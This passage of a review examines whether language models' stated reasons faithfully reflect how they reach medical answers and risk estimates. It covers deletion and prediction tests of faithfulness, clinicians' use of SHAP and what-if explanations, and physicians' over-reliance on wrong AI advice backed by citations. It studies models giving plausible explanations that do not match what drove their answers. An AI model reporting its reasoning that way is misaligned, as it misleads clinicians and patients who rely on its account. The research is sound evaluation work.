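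A less worrying explanation is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a model uses four clues and is nearly certain, removing one may leave its answer unchanged even though all four contributed. A model that is unsure, and therefore more often wrong, will change its answer after a small change to the question. The test counts only changes of answer, so it would also miss a fall in confidence from 99% to 70%.

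Another difficulty appears in one of the paper's worked cases, in which a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini correctly links these to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the facial features left its answer unchanged, while removing the heart defect changed it. But the paper also lists "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts whose removal changed the answer. It is hard to see what the researchers could have deleted, because the case as printed never mentions DiGeorge syndrome and mentions hypoparathyroidism only as an answer option, "low PTH".

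### Measuring faithfulness concept by concept

Matton and colleagues' own method can detect smaller effects, because it measures how much the whole spread of answers shifts. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the separate pieces of information in a question and rewrites the question without one of them. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of removing a piece of information is

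effect = Σ P_new(a) × ln[ P_new(a) / P_old(a) ]

where *a* runs over the possible answers, and P_old and P_new are their probabilities before and after the removal. If a model chose option A 90% of the time and option B 10%, and removing the patient's blood pressure makes it 50% each, the effect is 0.51. If the split moves only to 85% and 15%, the effect is 0.01. To reduce noise, the researchers estimate the probabilities for all questions together, on the assumption that similar kinds of information have effects of similar size.

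GPT-4o also checks how often the model's explanations imply that each piece of information mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite information in line with its influence, and a negative score means that they tend to cite the less influential information.

On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty is large (GPT-4o's 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.65), so the ranking is weak evidence of a real difference between the models. All three intervals lie above zero, so the explanations had some value, but they were not close to a full account of the reasons behind the answers.

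In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment.

| Information removed | Effect on Claude's answers | Claude's explanations citing it | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
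| Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had little effect, and never her mental status, which had the most. Whether this is a clear failure depends on what GPT-4o removed. The sentence that describes her as alert and oriented also contains the word "anorexic". If the edit removed that word too, the large effect may have come from losing the diagnosis, which Claude's explanations could well have mentioned under another heading.

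Choosing a treatment in an exam question is also different from estimating a risk, but the method would carry over easily. A tester could record the change in the estimated risk instead of the change in the mix of answers.

### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using a different test. They measure whether a model's stated reasons help an observer predict its answer about a similar patient.

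Suppose a model predicts that a 45-year-old man with chest pain does not have heart disease, and gives his young age and normal cholesterol as reasons. The observer then sees an otherwise identical record for a 62-year-old man with high cholesterol, and has to predict the model's answer. Someone who had read the reasons would probably expect the answer to change. In the experiment, the observers were five other language models, and each predicted the answer once with the reasons and once without.

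Mayne and colleagues took both patients in each pair from the same real dataset and let them differ in at most two fields. This avoids the impossible patients that editing records can create. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, one edit produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Three of their seven datasets were medical: heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The others covered income, staff leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each contributed 1,000 pairs, and every question had two possible answers. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the reasons removed:

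gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

| Model | Observers' accuracy without reasons | With reasons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |

The reasons helped for all 18 models tested in January 2026, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. Averaged over the models, the gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%).

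Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This was true of 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The count includes cases the observers might have got wrong without the explanation, so some may just have been hard to predict. In the breast cancer data, highly misleading explanations were 1.8 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. They were no more common when the patients differed in tumour grade, even though grade affected the models' answers most.

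### What a good prediction establishes

These results are good evidence that stated reasons contain information about how a model will treat similar patients, but weaker evidence that they describe how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. In the other families, it fell by two or three percentage points.

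The researchers take the difference as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own workings that an outsider lacks. The difference was consistent across all five model families, so it is probably real. But around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when a model without access to those workings wrote the reasons. Most of what the observers learned could therefore have come from any capable model writing about such a patient.

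The observers also expected the model's answer to change too often when they didn't see its reasons, a tendency that almost any explanation might correct. When the answer had stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the reasons and 18% of the time with them. The two strongest observers gained only about five percentage points in accuracy from the reasons, while the weaker three gained 11 or 12.

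A language model used as the observer may predict the tested model's answer without relying on the stated reasons at all if it already shares that model's medical knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises this problem in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that the score gives an explanation credit only for behaviour that an outsider could not already anticipate, so a model that behaves in an obvious way can score poorly even if its reasons are accurate.

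A model can have a high score and still be wrong. On the heart disease questions, the models' own accuracy ranged from 48% to 61%, where guessing would get about 50%. A doctor could use the stated reasons to predict such a model's answer for the next patient fairly well and still have no grounds to trust that answer.

Prediction tests can also compare stated reasons with lists of factor contributions like PRISM's. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes this comparison after putting the lists into words. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that in similar work by Hong and Roth, written reasoning helped observers substantially more than the lists did. This favours written reasoning, although a short list of weights is not meant to show how a model combines facts.

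### The case against the tests

In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit stated reasons. They object mainly to tests that edit the input. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Trivial changes, even removing a comma, can also alter an answer. And a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, in which case removing a fact has no effect.

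Bolla and colleagues' results support the point about trivial changes. Besides removing concepts, they reworded each question while trying to keep its clinical content the same.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
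| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting something the model had called important, so their deletion results are very weak evidence about faithfulness. For the other three, deletion had a clearly larger effect than rewording. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewordings and may have dropped details, but it shows why a deletion test needs a harmless edit as a control.

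Most of these objections are reasons to improve the tests rather than abandon them. Repeated runs account for random variation, and rewording measures sensitivity to phrasing. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that when an explanation cites a fact as a reason but the answer stays the same without it, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. They set prediction tests aside on the grounds that these rest on the same concepts. Mayne and colleagues checked how far random variation limited their result. For Qwen 3 32B, the model's reasons achieved a gain of 35.6%, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the reasons' shortfall from 100%.

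Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. The small advantage of a model's own reasons over borrowed ones is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Some of that advantage could come from a model rereading its own written working, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out any working, still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points.

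Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations partly by whether they help people make good decisions. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the conclusion to the doctor. This would work well for some of the evidence about Mrs Doyle. If a model argues that she is at risk because she turned down a visiting nurse, her doctor can check the refusal in the note without knowing anything about the model. But the doctor cannot check in the same way why her estimated risk is 35% rather than 20%. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a working test of faithfulness.

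### Readmission explanations of a thousand words

Developers and researchers have presented stated reasons as a form of transparency in clinical prediction. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots material from 300 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and asked for a diagnosis, billing codes and a readmission risk of low, medium or high, with explanations. DeepSeek-R1 classified readmission risk correctly for 72.6% of patients, OpenAI's o3 for 70.6%, and the three older models for between 33% and 41%.

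The 72.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "low" every time would be right for about 50% of patients. The bands reflect each patient's total admissions over the whole period of the dataset, not within 30 days, and half the patients had only one admission, which by the study's cut-offs should make them low risk. The researchers also report an F1 score that gives the three bands equal weight. DeepSeek-R1 was right for 94 more patients than LLaMA-3.1 but scored only 0.42 against 0.41, so its extra correct answers probably came mostly from the largest band.

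The researchers asked for explanations "to ensure transparency in the model's reasoning", but they did not test whether the stated reasons drove the model's answers. They entered each prompt once and never changed a fact to see how the output changed. The prompts contained the patient's complaints, medical and surgical history, laboratory results and imaging. They would probably have left out facts like Mrs Doyle's living alone, so no explanation could have cited them.

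The explanations for readmission also varied in length, averaging 54 words from the older models, 612 from DeepSeek-R1 and 1,112 from o3. A doctor would need about five minutes per patient to read an o3 explanation of average length. Longer explanations give a reader more claims to check, but without a test there is no reason to think they were more faithful.

### COPE and recovery after stroke

*COPE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes a model's written reasoning a step in the prediction. It predicts how disabled a patient will be about 90 days after a stroke, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One copy of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, reads the discharge summary and writes out the important clinical signs, its reasoning and a tentative prognosis. A second copy predicts the score from that text alone.

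On 372 patients from Stanford, COPE's score was exactly right for 32.8% and within one point for 74.4%. Its average error was 1.01 points, compared with 1.20 when the same model gave a score directly. With the same two steps, GPT-4.1 did no better than COPE.

This design improves on an explanation written after the answer because the second copy's only information about the patient is the text, so any information that affects the score must appear there. But the text includes a tentative prognosis. If the first copy writes "likely moderate disability", the second may convert that phrase to a 3 without using any of the signs listed above it. Those signs would then have no more influence on the score than reasons written after the answer.

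Liu and colleagues call COPE interpretable, but they did not test its faithfulness and acknowledge that they did not assess its interpretability for clinicians. Its two-step design would make faithfulness easy to test. A researcher could delete the prognosis from the text and see whether the second copy still gives the same score, then change one sign, such as the severity of the patient's weakness, and see whether the score changes. To find out why the first copy wrote what it did, the researcher would also have to edit the discharge summary.

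### Right signs, wrong answer

In the delirium study, GPT-4's explanation and answer visibly disagree. Delirium is sudden confusion, common in hospital patients. In *LLMs for clinical risk prediction*, Rezk, Cabanillas Silva and Dahlweid (2024) gave GPT-4 the records of 190 patients and asked for each one's risk of developing delirium, with reasons. GPT-4 raised only one false alarm but missed about 38% of the patients with delirium (35 of 92, calculated from the published rates). The researchers work for Dedalus Healthcare, which makes the prediction system they found more accurate than GPT-4, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

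In some of the missed cases, GPT-4's explanation identified the relevant signs, but the model did not classify the patient as at risk because delirium had not yet occurred, even though the prompt asked about future risk. When asked for a probability, it often replied that it had too little information.

Rezk and colleagues did not test faithfulness either, and they warn that GPT-4's explanations may not reflect the basis of its predictions. These explanations might have been fairly faithful, though, because the absence of delirium so far may have decided the answer. This could be tested by adding to the record that the patient was confused overnight. If the answer switched to "at risk" only then, the model was detecting delirium, not predicting it. A nurse who read the list of signs could still have recognised the danger and ignored the model's conclusion, but a system that gave only a yes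 or no would not have shown her those signs.

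## How clinicians read and rate explained risk estimates

The value of an explanation depends partly on how readers use it, which tests of faithfulness do not measure. Researchers have mostly studied readers by interviewing clinicians or asking them to rate examples. Most of the examples came from conventional models that used tabular records, but they include the same kind of factor list that PRISM produces.

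### What clinicians ask for

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use a system's output and what to do next. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. In Mrs Doyle's case, an expert might cite the model's AUROC, while her nurse would ask whether 35% is high enough to book a home visit.

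Someone still has to check the technical figures, because a cut-off of 30% makes sense only if the model's estimates are well calibrated. The clinicians largely left this checking to their institutions. They also reported little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

Staff on a Singapore programme that supports patients after discharge had similar priorities. According to *Lessons learned from the hospital to home community care program in Singapore*, clinicians need to know why the readmission model flagged a patient and, ideally, should also get a recommended next step. They also want a model that doesn't change often, so that they can learn where it does well and badly.

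### Bar charts, what-ifs and rules

Explanations of a single estimate often take one of three forms. For Mrs Doyle, a bar chart would show +0.7 for her two earlier admissions, +0.4 for heart failure, and so on. Such charts usually come from SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a popular method for estimating Shapley values. A what-if explanation, or counterfactual, would be that her estimate would be 21% instead of 35% if she had not been in hospital in the past year. A rule would be that a patient with heart failure and two recent admissions is at high risk, almost regardless of what else is in the record.

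Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed all three forms to 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The model used seven blood measurements to estimate the risk that a heart failure patient was about to get much worse. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. The rule used only two measurements and put the patient's risk between 67% and 100%. One cardiologist said this range would not help him decide whom to see first.

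Other small studies have had similar results. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten Italian clinicians about predictions of which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) included a pilot with ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians.

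| Study | Explanations compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | SHAP chart, what-if table, rule | SHAP ranked first by 12 of 15 |
| Brown and colleagues | Factor scores, what-if, rule | Factor scores had the strongest effects on trust and understanding |
| *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* | SHAP, decision tree, network of probabilities | SHAP preferred as the simplest |
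| *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* | SHAP chart for all patients, what-if, LIME (a simple equation fitted around one case) | Rated 4.5, 4.2 and 3.1 out of 5 |

The 4.5 in the last row is the rating for a chart of which factors matter most across all patients, which does not explain any individual patient's estimate. Physicians in that pilot also saw SHAP charts for single patients, but the published ratings don't cover those charts.

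Clinicians may also have preferred SHAP because it was shown as a bar chart. Haas and colleagues presented SHAP as coloured bars, the what-ifs as a table of numbers and the rule as text, so their ranking cannot separate the effect of the content from that of the layout. One cardiologist told them that "visualization beats text" in everyday practice.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one factor at a time and records how the estimate changes, to separate the effects of content and format on medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. They concluded that participants had probably been responding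 to the text. Since the German cardiologists preferred bars instead, a hospital should test a display on the staff who will use it.

Clinicians may also like a display but misread it. Of the 15 participants in Haas and colleagues' study, seven were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant, and six mistook the separate scenarios in the what-if table for one patient's results over time. An interviewer was there to correct them, but there would be none on a ward. Questions with right and wrong answers can catch such mistakes. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* asked 206 clinicians some questions of this kind, alongside its survey on three ways of drawing SHAP values for the risk of needing a ventilator.

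Even clinicians who liked the SHAP chart asked Haas and colleagues to add normal ranges and changes over time, since a steep rise in a blood result can matter more than its level. One said he could conclude little from an estimate of 83% alone, but would know to phone the patient at once if the risk had risen tenfold.

### What a trust rating measures

Researchers often present high ratings as evidence that an explanation works. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a 2026 paper on detecting abnormal heartbeats, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with a language model's text "increase trust" in the prediction. The paper calls the survey results "a strong validation", but it did not compare the cardiologists' decisions with and without the reports, and it notes in a table caption that the survey is not a prospective clinical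 validation.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies up to March 2023 and found no consistent effect of explanations on trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in every study. One study had two participants, and another did not report how many it had. The largest of the five favourable studies, with 295 physicians, found that those who considered AI results more explainable were also more willing to trust and use them. This link between two opinions may not mean that adding an explanation would raise trust.

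Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of ten studies on attitudes, four found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found a decrease and three found no effect, although they state in the abstract that explanations increased trust. A decrease can be desirable, because in two of the three studies that found one, the explanations accompanied wrong advice.

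Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, and only three dealt with triage or risk assessment.

Haas and colleagues' interviews show that people can rate an explanation more favourably than it warrants. When asked what each explanation revealed about the prediction's reliability, nine of the 15 participants responded positively about SHAP. But a chart of one patient's factors does not show how often the model is right, and a model trained on mislabelled patients would produce an equally tidy chart. Haas and colleagues consider their model unfit for clinical use, partly because it was based on only 118 patients.

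Brown and colleagues used five invented patients. The model rated all five as high-risk, and an expert confirmed that they would look high-risk to a clinician. More trust was therefore appropriate in every case, so the study could not show whether the explanations would also have raised trust in a false alarm. In a thesis on the Italian project, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although it classified only half the cases correctly. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians must have followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every right one.

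### Checking the list against the chart

Clinicians most often mention using explanations as a prompt to look at the patient again. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports that 12 of 14 doctors and nurses interviewed in Australian intensive care described using them this way. To let readers check whether the facts listed in an explanation are true, such as whether a nurse is going to visit Mrs Doyle, the list needs to show the exact inputs the model used and where each came from.

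A clinician can also use the facts listed in an explanation to judge whether the model weighs them sensibly, but only if the list faithfully reflects how the model reached its estimate. A list that is merely plausible can lead the clinician to accept the model's reasoning when it should be rejected.

Clinicians may simply look for agreement with their own views, even when the list is faithful. Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants linked their trust to how well the system matched their own thinking, and ten of Haas and colleagues' 15 noted approvingly that the SHAP chart matched their experience. Agreement is some evidence that a model is working, but a doctor and a model can both overlook the same fact. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which some doctors and pharmacists skipped the explanations, while others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

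One safeguard is for the clinician to estimate the risk before seeing the model's reasons. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist did this using patients' last two notes, then read a language model's explanations of its own predictions. The explanations never changed the endocrinologist's mind, although some sounded plausible but stressed weak or irrelevant signs. The researchers suggest that the explanations are therefore not unduly persuasive, but one specialist reading a handful of cases cannot establish that, especially for a tired junior doctor who sees the model's answer first.

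Rahman and colleagues also showed their participants two factor lists for the same alert, produced by different explanation methods. In one scenario, the first list's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the ward's alarm, and the second list omitted it. Such conflicts did not worry the clinicians much, provided the alert was accurate, and the researchers had deliberately chosen accurate alerts. On a ward, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is right, and a list that makes no sense may be one of the few early signs that the alert is wrong.

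Clinicians can check a model more thoroughly before it is used with patients. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether patients leaving intensive care will return or die within three days. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each factor, plus five curves for pairs of factors. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours reviewing all 85 curves and removed 18.

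Five of these concerned a blood-clotting test. One curve lowered the risk for patients with results in a certain high range, which reflected how the hospital used to run the test on heart surgery patients. The hospital changed its procedure in 2019, so the pattern would not hold for new patients. The team also removed every curve that combined two factors because they could not interpret them clinically. The edited model had an AUROC of 0.680, almost the same as the 0.681 before the researchers added the paired curves.

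This kind of check works because the model is made up of these curves, so removing one changes the predictions. It still depends on the judgement of the people doing it. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed that they tended to make up reasons for a curve without clear evidence, and that they deferred to the model more when a curve was harder to understand. They expect that another team would have removed a different set of curves.

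### Looking for something to treat

A doctor who sees what is raising a patient's risk will want to change it. Ruhe (2019), in *Interpretability of machine learning on the intensive care*, describes testing readmission software with 25 intensive care doctors. The first version of the software listed the five factors with the largest SHAP values. In one example, these included how many times staff had measured the average size of the patient's red blood cells (MCV). Ruhe's slides show how a doctor could misread this as advice to measure it more often ("So, I should measure MCV more often…?").

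The number of tests probably reflects how staff were treating the patient more than the state of the patient's blood, and ordering another test would not make the patient safer to send home. The second version included a disclaimer about causality and left out factors that were not clinically relevant. The list could still be faithful if the developers removed those factors from the model, but if they only hid them from the screen, the doctors got a list that was more sensible but explained the estimate less accurately.

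Haas and colleagues heard the same misreading with higher stakes. Their what-if table suggested that raising a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, would lower the estimated risk. One cardiologist said the table showed which treatments to pursue. Another warned that it might lead somebody to give a transfusion, which would be wrong. A third participant pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain and one of the model's most important factors.

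A list of factors can support a treatment decision only if the factors cause the outcome and treatment can change them. Readmission models rely heavily on factors that treatment can't change. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), admissions in the past 12 months had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.085, more than four times that of any other factor. No treatment can change Mrs Doyle's two earlier admissions. The next factor was the number of medicines, at 0.020, with higher numbers raising the estimate. Sicker patients take more medicines, so a doctor who stopped Mrs Doyle's heart tablets to lower her estimate could put her back in hospital.

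A list of factors can help clinicians find problems even if those factors are not causes. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that the SHAP chart would lead him to investigate anaemia or iron deficiency. That is worthwhile as long as low haemoglobin is a reliable sign that something may be wrong, because he would then base treatment on the test results and evidence from treatment trials. He also said he would take the chart into account when setting doses. For that, he would need evidence that the change in dose helps.

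### Justifying a decision

Clinicians also expect to use explanations to justify their decisions. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient so they could decide whether and how to act. The researchers add that clinicians must be able to justify such decisions to themselves and their patients. In the study by Haas et al., a few participants thought the SHAP chart would help in discussions with colleagues, and one suggested putting the short rule in a discharge letter.

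One of Rahman's participants, a junior doctor, worried that such tools become "bargaining chips" between members of a clinical team, because people trust data in black and white more than somebody's intuition. Suppose Mrs Doyle's nurse thinks she isn't ready to go home, and a colleague points to a risk estimate of 28%, broken down into five contributing factors. The numbers look more objective than the nurse's doubts, even if the model left out Mrs Doyle's mix-up with her tablets.

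A list of risk factors can justify a risk estimate only if the list is faithful, its facts are right, and the estimate is well calibrated for patients like this one. Even then, the list can't justify the decision to send a nurse on its own, because it can't show whether a visit would help Mrs Doyle more than it would help somebody else. The clinician must also have used the list when making the decision. If she adds it to the record afterwards, it may not describe her actual reasons, much like the reasons a language model states after it has already chosen its answer.

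### Explaining the estimate to the patient

Clinicians disagreed about whether these displays are suitable for patients. Four of Haas and colleagues' participants thought the SHAP chart could help in a consultation, while two had doubts. Participants split two to two on the what-if table. One cardiologist said that patients don't need to compare a blood result of 2,600 with one of 3,600 and only want to know whether things will get better or worse.

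Log-odds have to be converted to percentage points first, and there is more than one way to do this because the size of a contribution in percentage points depends on the starting risk. Starting from the national readmission rate of 14%, adding Mrs Doyle's earlier admissions raises the estimate by 11 points, to 25%. Removing them from her final estimate lowers it by 14 points. Her doctor should choose one method and use it for every factor.

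What-if statements are easier to say aloud but easier to misunderstand. The pilot in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* used the example "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", and a clinician praised the what-ifs as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". A patient with a 20% risk could take this to mean a new risk of 17% or of 5%. She could also hear it as a promise about what treatment would do for her, but a change in the model's output doesn't show that.

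An honest explanation for Mrs Doyle could be much simpler. If the hospital has checked the model's calibration, her doctor could say that about 35 in 100 patients with similar records return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor could add that her recent admissions are a large part of the reason for the estimate, then ask how she is managing her tablets at home and whether she would reconsider the visiting nurse.

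## Physicians' decisions when evidence seems to support wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 dermatology physicians act on a language model's advice by showing them its answers along with passages from medical texts. Most did better with this help. But when the model was wrong and a passage seemed to support it, they usually gave up a correct answer.

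### The CORA experiment

The system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), looks up medical texts before it answers. One language model searches a collection of skin disease guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether the results are sufficient and, if not, searches up to two more times. Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, then answers from the ten best passages and cites the ones it used.

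Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and either kept or changed their own. The researchers hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the judgments.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall. The published counts are enough to calculate how the results depended on whether CORA was right.

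| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when CORA was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. Someone who copied all of CORA's answers would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians did with its help. Physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, but CORA had given the same correct answer in six of those cases, so those six changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

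No physician in the experiment reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. None of the 44 wrong answers in the last row of the table became right, which suggests that this effect was small. This is not a clean test, though, because those questions were probably harder and CORA's wrong answer may have reassured physicians who had made the same mistake.

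### Two measures of reliance

Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians accepted 50% of wrong recommendations, but in some of these cases the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. Chanda and colleagues exclude such cases by using two measures devised by Schemmer and colleagues. Both measures cover only decisions in which following or ignoring the advice could change whether the physician was right.

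relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored CORA would score 0% and 100%. These physicians did neither, and they seem to have used the cited passages to decide when to switch.

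| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. If four more of the 23 physicians' answers had stayed the same, the 35% would have been 52%. The 95% confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so the difference is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

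The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not assign supportive passages at random. Physicians who were unsure of their answers may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so they might have called a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment cannot show that citations made them more likely to accept wrong answers than the answers alone would have.

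Physicians had reason to rely on passages that seemed to support CORA's advice. Among disagreements where either CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a passage seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But CORA was wrong in the other 23 cases where a passage seemed supportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

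### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Studies of language models' natural mistakes tend to have few to examine because the models are often right, so some researchers plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

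All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the average across all participants.

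The comparison group received correct advice, so the gap could reflect both harm from the errors and help that the first group missed. If physicians working alone would have scored 79%, each would account for about half of the gap. The trial had no group working alone, so its data cannot separate the two effects.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that a history of correct advice makes the problem worse. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Every radiologist saw the ten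 correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not measure how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

### Whether explanations help physicians catch errors

The readers in Dratsch's experiment had no explanation to check. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in JAMA that tested whether explanations help clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

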